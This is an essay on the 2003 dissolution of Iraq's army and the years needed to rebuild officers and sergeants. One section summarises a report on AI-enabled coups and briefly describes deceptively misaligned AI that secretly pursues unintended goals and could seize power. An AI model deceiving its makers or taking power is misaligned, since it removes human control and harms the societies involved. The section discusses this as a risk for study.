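# Disbanding the Iraqi army in 2003 and the difficulty of rebuilding dismantled security institutions

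## What an army or police force loses when it is dismantled

In May 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led body that governed Iraq after the invasion, barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs and dissolved the Iraqi army. The replacement army grew too slowly to contain the insurgency that followed. *An Unhappy Marriage* (2016), Florence Gaub's study of relations between Iraq's soldiers and its politicians, recounts how large parts of the old officer corps returned to service after 2005. The episode raises the general question of what a government loses when it dismisses an army, a police force or an intelligence service, and how long it takes to get it back.

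A dismantled army can replace its soldiers and equipment faster than its leaders. *Commission voices concern over budget cuts* (Lopez, 2016) reports a Senate committee hearing in February 2016 at which Raymond Chandler, formerly the US Army's most senior enlisted soldier, said that an army that needed to grow would get recruits and equipment, but that leaders would be the hard part. He estimated that it takes 20 years to make a brigade commander. The retired general Carter Ham estimated that a new brigade combat team, a fighting formation of a few thousand soldiers, normally takes two to three years to build, though he had seen one formed in 18 months when resources were unlimited. A growing army can build a brigade in much less than 20 years because it takes the commander from elsewhere in its own ranks, which a country that has dissolved its army cannot do.

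Besides its payroll and weapons, an army or police force has leaders at every rank, tacit skill, and institutional memory. Tacit skill is ability that people acquire by doing and pass on by working together, and written instructions do not fully capture it. Institutional memory includes the force's routines, its records, and its members' knowledge of who can do what. Dismissing the members damages all three, and they recover at different speeds.

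### Leaders, and the years they take

Edwards and Morrison point out in *Selecting and Classifying Future Naval Officers* that the armed services, unlike civilian organisations, cannot hire a chief executive from outside. With few exceptions, such as physicians, officers start at the lowest rank and must pass a series of selection boards to advance.

The alternative is to hire people directly into posts above the bottom, which personnel specialists call lateral entry. American law allows it for ranks up to colonel, but the services mostly confine it to professions they value for civilian skills, such as medicine, law and the chaplaincy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Officer Personnel Management* (2016). In 2010 the US Army also began commissioning some civilians directly as captains, in fields such as engineering, finance and intelligence. The US Navy uses lateral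 entry sparingly, partly because somebody has to judge what a person's outside experience is worth in naval terms and then fit that person into the system, according to CNA, a research organisation that studies the navy.

The retired general Stanley McChrystal has said that many chief executives could walk in and serve as generals tomorrow. Critics answer that leaders in fighting units need deep knowledge of military systems, tactics and decision-making. McChrystal's argument looks most plausible for generals, whose work has much in common with running a large firm. It offers little support for hiring outsiders to command battalions, since no civilian employer trains people to manoeuvre infantry companies under fire. Police chiefs are somewhat easier to replace because a town can often recruit one from another town, but this also fails if a government dismisses every force at once.

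A lost colonel's replacement has to come from the people who were lieutenants two decades earlier. The table shows the usual American timetable for promotion. The officer figures are the expectations that accompanied a 1980 law on officer careers, as listed by the Congressional Research Service. The sergeant figures come from a chart by Dan Dailey, then the Sergeant Major of the Army, in Defense News' *SMA* (2016).

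| Rank | Typical post | Years of service on reaching the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | Commands a company | 4 |
| Major | Runs operations for a battalion, or is its second in command | 9–11 |
| Lieutenant colonel | Commands a battalion | 15–17 |
| Colonel | Commands a brigade | 21–23 |
| Staff sergeant | Leads a squad | 5–7 |
| Sergeant first class | Senior sergeant of a platoon | 9–12 |
| Master sergeant or first sergeant | Senior sergeant of a company | 12–15 |
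| Sergeant major | Senior sergeant of a battalion or larger unit | 17–20 |

Other American accounts give similar figures. *What is an Army Officer?*, a Louisiana State University recruiting page, gives about 11 years to major and says a battalion commander has charge of hundreds of soldiers. Bernard Rostker of RAND told the Senate in *Reforming the American Military Officer Personnel System* (2015) that officers become majors at about year ten and hold their command posts over the following ten to 12 years. Chandler's figures are 15 years for a first sergeant and 20 for a sergeant major or battalion commander. His figure for a battalion commander is slightly higher than the table's, probably because officers hold the rank for a while before they get the command.

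The majors, lieutenant colonels and senior sergeants in the table are an army's mid-grade leaders. They turn a general's intention into instructions that a 20-year-old soldier can follow, and almost all have served in the force for at least ten years.

Replacing senior officers takes many new officers as well as time, because many never reach the higher ranks. The planners of the 1980 law projected that 65% of an entering group of officers would reach major, 41% lieutenant colonel and 18% colonel. The projection allowed for death, disability and the limits on promotion, but not for resignations or voluntary retirements. At those rates, an army that wants 100 lieutenant colonels must commission at least 240 lieutenants about 16 years beforehand, and one that wants 100 colonels must commission more than 550.

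An army can promote officers faster than it usually does in peacetime if the government accepts less experienced commanders. The legal minimum periods in each rank add up to six and a half years to reach major and nine and a half to reach lieutenant colonel, well short of the usual figures. An army in need can also promote a larger share of its candidates, though this makes it less selective. However, faster promotion works only on officers who are already in service. It can help a small army grow quickly, but it does much less for a government that has no officers left to promote.

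### Skill and memory

Officers spend much of those years practicing. *Infantry Branch* (2017), the U.S. Army's career guide for infantry officers, lists the posts an officer should hold and roughly how long each should last. A new lieutenant should finish the initial courses within about ten months, then ideally lead a platoon for a year. A captain takes another course and commands a company for 12 to 18 months. A major goes through staff college, then serves as operations officer or second in command of a battalion, or runs operations for a brigade. Battalion command comes after that. The Army writes that there is "no substitute" for company command, and it repeats the phrase for the major's posts.

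The army offers this as professional judgement, without measurements. Still, the sequence helps to explain why a government cannot replace the missing years with a longer school course. An officer learns to command a company by commanding one, under a battalion commander who has done it before and with sergeants who know the routine. This requires a working battalion, so a captain has nowhere to practise once the army is dissolved, even if all its manuals survive.

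An institution can also lose tacit skill while it is still intact. *The State of the US Army*, published by the US Army War College, describes a generation of American field artillery officers with limited experience of massing fires, or firing many guns at one target together. Those officers had the rank and training but lacked practice. A count of the former colonels a country could call back therefore overstates the skill they would bring.

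Only part of an institution's memory is kept in files. Rostker described a US Army trial called Green Pages, in which units advertised their vacancies and officers applied for them. The units needed a great deal of prodding to describe the jobs, and half of the participating officers found the descriptions too sparse. In the same testimony, Rostker explained how senior officers, especially in the navy, pick out promising juniors and steer them into posts that prepare them for high command. If those senior officers were dismissed, the personnel files would remain, but much of the officers' judgement about whom to trust with what would be lost.

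The occupation authority at first meant to reform Iraq's Ministry of Defence, then built a new one from scratch in six months. Civilians staffed it for the first time in Iraqi history. Gaub allows that this may have strengthened civilian control of the army, but it left the ministry with no institutional memory and no precedent for its role. The old officers who returned to the army distrusted the American methods behind the new force and, in Gaub's account, never managed to pass their expertise and memory on to the new government.

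### Purge or dissolution, recall or regrowth

How much a government loses depends first on whether it purges the force or dissolves it. A purge removes some members but keeps the structure. When Nouri al-Maliki, Iraq's prime minister from 2006 to 2014, had Kurdish officers in the two army divisions in Mosul replaced with loyalists, the divisions kept their soldiers, equipment and reporting lines. A purged army can fill vacancies by promoting the next rank down, although it loses experience. Dissolution legally abolishes the whole force, so there is no next rank to promote, and the force's routines end the day its members stop being paid.

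Military planners use the term reconstitution for restoring a force to the point where it can do its former job. The force's leaders can come from recall or regrowth. Recall brings back people who have already served, usually after a short refresher course. Regrowth slowly develops recruits into leaders through training, service and promotion. In 2007 Martin Dempsey, the American general then in charge of training the Iraqi army, said that the military academies had been producing second lieutenants for about three years, but that nobody could produce majors, lieutenant colonels and brigadier generals that quickly. He had relied on recalled officers for those ranks, and Gaub quotes his warning that "the pool of qualified recalls is beginning to thin out". On the American promotion timetable, an Iraqi who became a second lieutenant in 2004 would have reached lieutenant colonel between 2019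 and 2021.

Recall is the quick route only while there are people to recall. They get older, find other work, emigrate or join the other side. American officers typically receive their commissions at 22, and most career officers have left by 52, according to RAND's Rostker, so a lieutenant colonel dismissed at 40 has about 12 years before the age at which that system would have retired him anyway. This limit is a personnel policy, which a desperate government could ignore up to a point. Regrowth is slower and has no such time limit, but it needs the same experienced people to teach recruits. A country that waits until the last of them is too old can therefore neither recall them nor have them train replacements.

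Armies that expect to shrink and grow again try to prepare for this. Breaking Defense reported that Jack Stultz, then commander of the US Army Reserve, was considering an inactive reserve whose members would keep a tie to the army without being liable to deploy. This was meant to preserve experience so that the army would not have to rebuild it in every crisis. A stronger safeguard is a cadre, a small trained core that an army maintains so it can build a larger force around it.

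Nataraj, Markel and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Army's Ability to Regenerate Its Active Component End Strength*, modelled how the US Army could grow again after shrinking to 450,000 or 420,000 full-time soldiers. They gave it five years to recover the capacity it had in 2009, at the height of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It would need about 95,000 additional enlisted soldiers in the first case and 127,000 in the second. In their model the army could find them, but in most conditions only by lowering its recruiting standards. It would spend most of the first year getting authorisation and hiring and training recruiters, and its strength would not increase meaningfully until the third year.

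Their calculation assumes that enlisted soldiers are interchangeable, which they acknowledge is optimistic. They warn that some specialised skills may be impossible to build up quickly. They therefore advise the army to keep more mid-grade leaders than it currently needs, keep enough people in the specialisms that take longest to learn, and study cadre formations as one way of preparing to expand. That army still has more than 400,000 serving soldiers and all its schools, so a government that has dissolved its force starts from a much weaker position.

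### Why the question has come up about AI

The same question now arises about forces that a ruler might dismiss because machines can do their work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the underlying argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI. They observe that even dictators rely on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and that this dependence spreads power through society. AI systems more capable than human experts, together with robots able to do a soldier's physical work, could remove that dependence, because a leader could replace those people with systems loyal to one person or a small group. A leader who had seized power with human help could later replace even close allies. The report also considers a coup that relies on deceptively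 misaligned AI, meaning systems that secretly pursue goals their makers did not intend. Such a coup, it says, might succeed for a time, until the systems took power for themselves. A ruling group whose machines failed or stopped obeying would want to go back to using human soldiers, police and officials to make people obey. It could do so only if it was still able to rebuild the forces it had let go, and by then its former colonels and sergeants might have been out of uniform for years.

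## Iraq, May 2003: the two orders and what became of the dismissed

Paul Bremer, a retired American ambassador who had never been to Baghdad, arrived there on 12 May 2003 to run the Coalition Provisional Authority. On 16 May he signed Order 1, which began de-Baathification, the removal of Baath Party members from public employment. On 23 May he signed Order 2, which abolished the armed forces, the intelligence services and the Ministry of Defence. The civilian ministries remained after Order 1, with fewer managers, but the soldiers dismissed under Order 2 had no institution to return to.

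### Order 1: the purge

Order 1 barred members of the party's top four ranks from working for the government. It also covered officials in the top three layers of every ministry, whatever their party rank, but accounts of this rule differ. *US Blunders in Iraq* (Pfiffner, 2010) says the order removed these officials, including people who were not senior in the party. *Orders of Disorder* (Graff, 2023), which draws on interviews with a dozen former American officials, describes a milder rule, under which they were questioned about their party links and could face a criminal investigation. Graff's version is closer to the order's wording, under which an official lost his post if he was found to be a full member of the party, even a junior one.

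The purge had grown in two months. Before the war Jay Garner, the retired general who ran the first, short-lived occupation office, thought removing the top two people in each ministry would be enough. Military planners had in mind the top two ranks of the party, or perhaps 6,000 people. On 9 May Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, handed Bremer a draft that removed the top three ranks and left the fourth for case-by-case decisions, but the final order covered all four.

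Bremer forecast that about 20,000 people would lose their jobs. He explained in an oral history interview for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that the Baath Party had about two million members and the order affected only the top 1%. Later counts are higher, but they disagree. Salisbury (2024), in *Too Soft*, gives Bremer's forecast as 15,000 and puts the removals at more than 30,000 over 18 months. Byman (2008), in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, puts them at perhaps 30,000. Pfiffner's total is 85,000 to 100,000, including 40,000 schoolteachers who had joined the party only to keep their jobs.

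Some of the gap may come from what each author counted. Salisbury counts people removed from their posts within a fixed period, while Pfiffner gives a total for everyone the order affected, drawing on officials' memoirs and a journalist's history of the war. The lowest of these counts is one and a half times Bremer's figure of 20,000, and the highest is five times that figure.

In the Health Ministry, Pfiffner reports, the purge forced out a third of the staff and eight of the top 12 officials. Bremer calls it a myth that the purge stripped the government of its personnel. He says the ministers and their deputies had fled before Baghdad fell, and experienced civil servants kept every ministry working until Iraqi ministers took over in September. He thinks these civil servants were slowed by caution, because under Saddam an official could be killed for a wrong decision. Both accounts could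 be accurate, since a ministry can stay open after losing most of its senior staff, even if most of those left to run it are used to waiting for instructions.

Bremer soon handed de-Baathification to an Iraqi commission under Ahmed Chalabi, a returned exile who wanted a wider purge. Salisbury describes the commission as secretive and says its appeals process existed mostly on paper. By April 2004 Bremer was admitting in public that the policy had been "poorly implemented", and he later said that he should have given it to a panel of non-political Iraqi lawyers.

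By then de-Ba'athification was hard to stop. Terrill's 2012 US Army War College study, *Lessons of the Iraqi De-Ba'athification Program for Iraq's Future*, found that American officials who wanted to soften the policy had little success once Iraqis controlled it. The commission's successor was still disqualifying leading Sunni candidates in the 2010 parliamentary election. The policy also had public support. Bremer says his polls consistently showed 94% or 95% of Iraqis in favour. A government can in principle reverse a purge by rehiring people, but this one had created a commission with its own powers and political backers, who had strong reasons to keep it going.

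### Order 2: the dissolution

The annex to Order 2 lists the bodies that the Coalition Provisional Authority (2003) abolished. They included the Ministry of Defence, the army, navy, air force and air defence force, and Saddam's elite troops, the Republican Guard and Special Republican Guard. The list also included the intelligence and security services, Saddam's bodyguards, four paramilitary groups, the National Assembly and the National Olympic Committee. Syria's new rulers carried out a similarly sweeping dissolution after December 2024.

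Order 2 cancelled every rank the old regime had granted, released all conscripts and dismissed everybody else who worked for the listed bodies. It backdated the dismissals to 16 April, so soldiers learned in late May that they had been out of work for five weeks. It promised them a termination payment without naming a sum. The policy paper Bremer sent to Washington with the draft set it at one month's pay. Those already drawing a pension, including war widows, would keep it. Soldiers still serving could not claim one, even if they had served long enough to retire under the old rules.

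Senior party members would get no payment, and Order 2 presumed that every officer ranked colonel or above was a senior member unless he could show otherwise. Officers of that rank are the hardest to replace, and rank was a poor guide to party membership. According to RAND's history of the occupation, *After Saddam* (2008), the old army's personnel records later turned up and showed that some generals had never joined the party and some lower-ranking officers were senior members.

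The authority planned to start again with a small force called the New Iraqi Corps. Former soldiers below the rank of colonel could apply, but Walter Slocombe, Bremer's adviser on security, told him in *Recommendations concerning Dissolution of Entities and Payment Policies* (2003) that the number of places would be "very limited, especially for officers". Coalition forces could also hire former soldiers for jobs such as guarding buildings, but only as individuals, not as their old units. This rule broke up groups of men who had worked together for years, and much of an army's tacit skill lies in such groups.

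Pfiffner counts 385,000 people in the armed forces, 285,000 in the Interior Ministry, which ran the police, and 50,000 in presidential security units, and he treats all three as dissolved. He is wrong about the Interior Ministry, which is not in the annex. In a memo of 19 May, Bremer told Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, that he was leaving it alone for the time being because it oversaw the police, the customs service and, "incredibly, the sewer system". Britain's official Iraq Inquiry also concluded that Order 2 dissolved neither the ministry nor the police. It cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account that an early draft would have abolished the ministry, and that Garner objected to save the police. Without the Interior Ministry, Pfiffner's total is 435,000, close to the memo's estimate of some 400,000 employees in the Ministry of Defence alone.

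The police were kept but were not effective. Bremer later wrote that the force had proved unreliable and that Iraqis mistrusted it. Byman notes that before the war the CIA had rated the police as largely well trained and professional, when most of them were incompetent and brutal. Keeping an institution does not preserve skills that its members lack.

### How the plan to keep the army was reversed

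On 12 March 2003, about a week before the invasion, President Bush and his National Security Council agreed to keep the Iraqi army and use it to help secure the country. According to RAND, the council's staff drew up guidance for army units to stay in their garrisons, because demobilising hundreds of thousands of men at once would put them out of work. The units would work on reconstruction while the Americans reorganised them, and three to five regular divisions would form the core of a new army. Only the Republican Guard, the Special Republican Guard and the paramilitaries would be disbanded.

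Garner planned to purge the army's top ranks. He told Graff that he had meant to bring back perhaps one or two generals, vet the colonels carefully and keep everybody from lieutenant colonel down, which would have saved nearly all of the army's mid-grade leaders. The Pentagon had lined up a contractor, Military Professional Resources Inc., which had helped to rebuild Croatia's army in the 1990s.

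The planners assumed that Iraqi units would surrender as whole formations, as many had in 1991, and hand over their bases and vehicles. Instead the soldiers went home and looters emptied the bases. In Washington in early May, Bremer and Slocombe concluded that the old plan was no longer workable and that it would be better to build a new army from the bottom up. Rumsfeld approved an outline on 9 May. On 14 May, two days after reaching Baghdad, Bremer ordered American officers to stop negotiating with the Iraqi military.

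When Bremer met a group of Iraqi politicians on 16 May, some asked him to extend the purge to the army and security services, according to the Iraq Inquiry, and he promised a further announcement within days. On 22 May he told Bush by letter and video link that he planned to disband the army, and he signed the order the next day.

Few people had a say in the order to disband the army. Pfiffner's list of officials who were not consulted includes Secretary of State Colin Powell, National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice, CIA director George Tenet and General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bremer maintains that the Joint Chiefs had cleared the order. Feith said he had received detailed comments from them, but Myers could recall no real debate, and his deputy said nobody had asked for the chiefs' advice. Graff reports that when Bremer described the plan over the video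 link, Bush was silent for about ten seconds and then told Bremer that he was the man on the ground. Bremer took the lack of objections as approval. Three years later Bush told a biographer that the policy had been to keep the army intact and that it "didn't happen".

The American ground commander in Iraq, General David McKiernan, later denied having seen the order. Slocombe wrote in his cover note of 17 May that McKiernan had reviewed both the draft order and the payment plan but had not commented formally. The draft's wording may explain part of the disagreement. It named the Republican Guard but covered the regular army only through a clause about everything subordinate to the Ministry of Defence. A busy general could have missed that clause, although the attached payment plan did mention dissolving the armed forces.

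Pfiffner suspects that Vice President Dick Cheney was behind the decision. His evidence is mostly that Cheney's staff never defended or explained it, and that Tenet reported Bremer had said the decision was made above Rumsfeld's level. Graff's later interviews suggest instead that Bremer and Slocombe proposed it, Rumsfeld accepted it and Bush let it pass. This fits RAND's finding that officials in Washington had decided the matter before Bremer left for Baghdad, even though Slocombe finished the text there. Graff also found that the people who issued the two orders did not consider either an especially big decision. According to Bremer, only two journalists came to the press conference Slocombe called to announce the dissolution.

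### Had the army already dissolved itself?

Bremer and Slocombe have defended Order 2 ever since by arguing that there was no army left to disband. On 17 April General John Abizaid, deputy head of the American command for the region, had reported that no Iraqi units were still under arms. Slocombe recalled that looters had taken the wiring out of the barracks walls and stolen the urinals. The Iraq Inquiry's *Security Sector Reform* records that Jonathon Riley, a British general who helped to train the new army, told the inquiry that the old one had disbanded itself before Bremer acted.

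The soldiers had gone home partly because the Americans told them to. From June 2002, Pfiffner writes, American aircraft dropped leaflets urging Iraqi troops not to fight and promising that those who stayed out of the war could rejoin the army after Saddam. Frank Miller, who ran defence policy on the National Security Council staff, summed up the message for Graff as "Go away, and we'll call you back." When Slocombe called the Iraqi soldiers cowards, an American colonel, John Agoglia, told him that they had done exactly what they were asked and were waiting to be recalled.

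That recall had begun. Slate recounts that Paul Hughes, an American colonel on Garner's staff, spent weeks contacting Iraqi officers and paying them to call up their troops. By mid-May 137,000 men had registered to return. Abizaid had approached former generals about coming back, and they had responded positively. Tenet wrote in his memoirs that, according to intelligence estimates, most of the army could be back within two weeks.

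There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Hughes told Pfiffner that a $20 payment was a main motive for the enlisted men, so many of those who registered may have wanted the money more than the work. The men who registered made up little more than a third of the 385,000 in the armed forces. Nobody tested the two-week estimate, which comes from an official who opposed the order and whose agency had misjudged the Iraqi police. Garner's figure was much smaller, about 40,000 soldiers ready to come back.

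Even Garner's figure would have been enough for the army Bremer wanted, which RAND describes as three divisions with about 40,000 people in all. Bremer argued that a recall would have meant sending American troops into Shia villages to force conscripts back under officers they hated. That is a good argument against recalling the whole army, but it does not apply to 40,000 volunteers. Willingness to serve was not the obstacle either, since by June 2004 some 60% of the new army's officers and men had served in the old one, according to an article for the Lowy Institute by a former member of the authority.

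Bremer was right that the army's buildings, equipment and assembled units were gone. But most of the soldiers were still in the country, and the officers still knew their jobs and how to find their men. Replacing colonels also takes much longer than replacing barracks. The army had stopped functioning in April, and Order 2 then took away the ranks, pay and chain of command through which it might have started again.

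The political objection to a recall was harder to answer. Saddam's army had waged what Bremer describes as a genocidal campaign against the Kurds in the 1980s, and it had helped crush the Shia uprising of 1991. Kurds and Shia together made up about 80% of the population. The Kurdish leaders Masoud Barzani and Jalal Talabani told Bremer that the Kurds would secede if he recalled the army, while Shia leaders took the rumours of a recall to mean "Saddamism without Saddam". The officer corps was mostly Sunni and top-heavy, with 11,000 or 12,000 generals compared with about 300 in the American army.

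Bremer's favourite evidence comes from Fallujah, west of Baghdad. In the spring of 2004 the US Marines recalled a brigade of the old army there under its former commander. Several Iraqi ministers resigned or threatened to, and the brigade went over to the insurgents. But the recall came a year late, in a city already in revolt, so it is little evidence of what carefully vetted units would have done in May 2003. New soldiers did badly too. RAND records that in April 2004 a coalition-trained battalion of the new army came under fire on the way to Fallujah and refused to go on.

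The authority could also have postponed the choice by keeping the soldiers enlisted, paying them to stay at home, dismissing the worst commanders and waiting for an Iraqi government to decide what sort of army it wanted. Kurdish and Shia leaders might have accepted this more readily than armed units on the streets, though nobody seems to have proposed it to them. From July 2003 the authority paid most of the old soldiers to stay at home, but by then it had cancelled their ranks and told them their army no longer existed.

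### Protests and stipends

Iraq's soldiers had received no pay since February 2003, and prices were rising. Thousands demonstrated in several cities after Baghdad fell, and more protested after Order 2. Some had already started to register for emergency payments when the order was issued. One soldier complained that he and others had risked execution by going home as Bush had asked. Protesters carried banners calling the dissolution "a humiliation to the dignity of the nation".

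Bremer warned in his memo of 19 May that cutting off everyone on a military or security pension, in such a heavily militarised society, could cause serious discontent, more terrorism and much more crime. In a paper two days earlier, Slocombe had advised him not to promise any payment before 1 July unless somebody could show how to make it. The authority therefore dismissed the soldiers knowing that it would probably be unable to pay them for at least five weeks. Bremer has since said that he regrets not announcing the dissolution and the payments together.

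Part of the problem was that the authority did not know whom to pay, because it had no list of the army's members and no contact with the officials who had kept one. Order 2 gave it ownership of all the Defence Ministry's records, but it did not know where they were. According to RAND, former ministry staff then came forward with several hard drives of personnel files, and the authority hired them to build a searchable database. In the spring of 2004 it discovered that they had written the software so that only they could readily see who had been a senior Baathist or had a criminal record. When anyone else searched, that information could be missing from the results. The Iraqis said that the restriction applied only when they were away. Some American officials suspected that they were protecting people's pensions, or worse.

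The authority announced monthly stipends in June and began paying them in July. Enlisted professionals received $50 a month and the most senior generals $150, while conscripts got a single payment of $40. Senior party members, the Special Republican Guard and one of Saddam's militias got nothing. The authority had evidently softened its presumption that every colonel and general was a senior Baathist, since the pay scale ran up to three-star generals. It made the payments first through nine payment centres and later through 159 banks. By January 2004 about 280,000 people were receiving regular payments and the protests had stopped, although complaints about missing money continued.

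The payments did less to restore the officers' pride. RAND cites interviews with former soldiers and officers in which the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, found that much of the anger came from nationalism, humiliation and nostalgia for the old army's privileges. Bremer accepts that some officers joined the insurgency but says their reasons were political, since they were being paid. This seems plausible for a colonel in 2004, but it is less convincing for the weeks between April and July 2003, when officers were not being paid.

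### From the army to the insurgency

Former soldiers joined the insurgency early. Byman describes its first members as former government, military and intelligence officials, along with tribal chiefs, criminals and businessmen. Many recruits in Fallujah were unemployed, and most of those had served in the army or the security services. One reporter described professional officers as the "backbone" of the insurgency. They had military training and knew where to find large stores of weapons in a country where some 250,000 tons of munitions had gone missing. Some insurgents used Syria as a haven.

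Relationships formed in Saddam's elite units and security services also gave the new groups a ready-made network. After Bremer cancelled their ranks, officers still knew which of their former sergeants could handle explosives and which could keep a secret. The Iraqi state had lost this knowledge, and some of the men who had it were now working for the state's enemies.

The dismissed officers were later accused of building Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of northern and western Iraq in 2014. According to an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, there is good evidence that some of them helped create it. The best-known evidence comes from the papers of Samir al-Khlifawi, known as Haji Bakr, which the journalist Christoph Reuter described in *Der Spiegel* in 2015. Khlifawi had been an intelligence colonel in Saddam's air defence force, one of the bodies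 listed in the annex to Order 2. His handwritten plans set out how the group would spy on and then take over towns in Syria, and Reuter saw in them the methods of Saddam's police state.

Craig Whiteside of the US Naval War College replied in 2017 that Baathist influence on Islamic State was a myth. In his account, the group took its ideas and structure from its predecessor, the jihadist organisation that Abu Musab al-Zarqawi had led in Iraq since the early insurgency. The former officers who rose in the group, he argued, did so as committed jihadists who had given up Baathism.

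Whiteside is more convincing about who set the group's aims, because one man's papers cannot show that Baathists were in charge. But Khlifawi's conversion does not rule out Reuter's point about methods, since an officer can still use his training after his beliefs change. It is less clear how much of this to blame on Order 2. Eleven years of war separated the order from the group's conquests of 2014, and some of these men might have become jihadists even if they had kept their commissions.

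### How much the dissolution added to the violence

Pfiffner argues that the two orders did much to fuel the insurgency. They took away the incomes of hundreds of thousands of families, damaged public services, left the streets without security and turned trained, armed men against the Americans. Byman agrees that both orders were mistakes but gives them a smaller share of the blame.

Byman concludes that no single change of policy would have transformed the first months of the occupation, though better decisions would have made a full-scale insurgency less likely and smaller. The timing of the early violence supports him. American soldiers killed 15 Iraqis in Fallujah on 28 April, almost four weeks before Order 2, and gunmen were already shooting at American troops in Ramadi in May. Whatever Bremer did about the army, the Sunni minority would still have lost its hold on the country and feared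 the Shia majority. Years of war and sanctions had worn the state down, and the looting had discredited the occupiers within days.

He still argues that the army could have guarded neighbourhoods, worked on reconstruction and gathered intelligence that the Americans had no other way of getting. Above all, he thinks, it would have shown Sunnis that they would keep some influence in at least one important institution. He acknowledges the risk of a coup, but thinks that removing the most senior commanders would have dealt with it in the short term. Graff is more doubtful, and thinks that keeping the army might have been the better policy but would not have guaranteed peace.

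The dissolution did more damage because the Americans had so few troops. Many estimates put the number needed for the occupation at close to 500,000. The coalition had fewer than 185,000 in Iraq in May, and that number soon fell by about 30,000. The 137,000 Iraqis who had registered to return would, in numbers alone, have filled over 40% of the gap in May. Many would have been poor soldiers and some disloyal, but they spoke Arabic and knew the country, and no other force of that size was available in 2003.

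Attacks on coalition forces rose from several hundred in June to around 1,000 in November, and American deaths in hostile incidents rose from 15 to 58. By then several American military officials and members of Congress were proposing to bring back parts of the old army, particularly its logistics units and mid-level officers who had not been close to Saddam. Some members of the Iraqi Governing Council, the Iraqi politicians who advised the authority, were also reconsidering the decision to disband it. Bremer's authority refused to bring units back. Slocombe argued that it would be a mistake to turn a principal tool of Saddam's oppression into the guardian of a new democracy. The old officers returned in large numbers only later, after more of them had found other work, left the country or taken up arms against the new state.

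## Iraq, 2003 to 2026: building a new army

The occupation authority wanted a small army that would guard Iraq's borders and stay out of politics. It planned three divisions totalling about 40,000 people, roughly a tenth of the old Ministry of Defence's workforce. By the summer of 2008, the new ministry had more than 206,000 people on its payroll. Its army was fighting insurgents and militias inside Iraq and rehiring thousands of Saddam Hussein's officers.

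### The small army of Order 22

Paul Bremer created the new force in August 2003 with Coalition Provisional Authority Order 22, *Creation of a New Iraqi Army* (2003). He assigned it to defend the country's territory and important installations, and barred it from enforcing domestic law or intervening in politics. He made himself its civilian commander-in-chief and left a future Iraqi government to decide whether to keep it.

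The soldiers were volunteers who signed on for up to 26 months and could then extend for 24 months at a time. An American squad leader has usually served for five to seven years, so an Iraqi private would have had to sign on three times to gain as much experience.

Order 22 let men with military experience, including members of the old army, apply to join the new one unless they had worked for Saddam's security organs. Members of the top four Baath ranks needed the authority's permission. Both officers and enlisted men could join above the bottom rank, a practice known as lateral entry that other armies mostly avoid. Bremer also suspended five of the old military codes, the oldest dating from 1940, so returning officers would have to learn new rules.

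The new army broke down when commanders sent it to fight Iraqis. In April 2004 a battalion turned back on its way to Fallujah. Its men had enlisted in a force meant for national defence, and many said they had not joined to fight their countrymen. Martin Dempsey, then commander of the American division in Baghdad, estimated that month that about 40% of the Iraqi security forces had walked off the job and about 10% had worked against the Americans. In November most of Mosul's police deserted when insurgents attacked the city.

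Between those two failures, in May 2004, President Bush transferred responsibility for organising, equipping and training all Iraqi forces to US Central Command, according to the *Interim Analysis of Iraqi Security Force Information* (2008) by SIGIR, the American audit office for Iraq's reconstruction.

### Growing during a war

The United States planned from the outset to withdraw its troops by 2007, as Gaub recounts, so the Iraqi army had to build its institutions quickly while fighting an insurgency. The army was not ready to contain the violence, which also kept it from completing this work.

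Recruiting and training sped up in 2005. By 2007 the army was taking in 14,000 men every five weeks, and in six years it quadrupled to nearly 200,000 on paper. Almost all its soldiers had some American training, but Gaub writes that this was little more than basic training and typically lasted three to five weeks. Men who had served before took a three-week course, while new recruits got five weeks at first and 13 later.

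Many of these soldiers soon left. The Department of Defense's June 2008 quarterly report to Congress, *Measuring Stability and Security in Iraq*, said the army was losing 2.5% of its personnel a month, partly because its casualty rate was two to three times the coalition's. At that rate, an army loses about a quarter of its personnel in a year, along with the experience they have gained since basic training.

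The American command decided to build combat units first because it wanted Iraqi battalions on the streets as soon as possible. It knew that these battalions would depend on coalition forces for supplies, transport and other support. Supply units came later, and in September 2007 an independent commission judged that the army would be unable to supply itself for at least two years.

Growth worsened the shortage of leaders because every new battalion needed its own officers and sergeants. SIGIR found that the authorised strength of all Iraqi security forces, including the police, rose from 390,000 in September 2007 to about 573,000 six months later. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki also ordered the army's divisions to recruit to 20% above their authorised strength, so that enough soldiers would be present despite leave and absences. The training centres could supply extra privates within weeks,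 but not experienced sergeants to lead them.

### Counting the missing leaders

Counts of how many leadership posts the army had filled disagree. Gaub's figures for 2008, 73% of officers and 69% of sergeants, come from the Pentagon's report to Congress that March. The Pentagon's *9010 Report to Congress Dec 08* (2009), dated 9 January 2009, gives 70% and 68%. A later American count, for November 2008, was much lower. The figures for 2007 and 2010 come from StrategyPage's *Iraq And The Great Sergeant Shortage* (2010), an unsourced article on a military news site.

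| Date | Officer posts filled | Sergeant posts filled |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 65% | 38% |
| March 2008 | 73% | 69% |
| January 2009 (date of report) | 70% | 68% |
| November 2008 (later count) | 57% | 45% |
| 2010 | Most | Over 50% |

The counts probably used different definitions of a required post, since the army is unlikely to have lost a third of its sergeants in a few weeks at the end of 2008. The figures of 38%, 45% and just over 50% look like a slow improvement measured in one way, while 69% and 68% seem to measure something else. On the lower figures, the army still lacked almost half its sergeants seven years after the dissolution, and on the higher ones it lacked almost a third after five years.

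The percentages also don't show changes in the number of posts. The September 2008 edition of the Department of Defense's *Measuring Stability and Security in Iraq* reported that 3,760 officers rejoined the armed forces between January and July. Yet the share of officer posts filled was slightly lower at the end of the year than in March. Some officers must have left, but the army was probably also adding posts about as fast as it could fill them.

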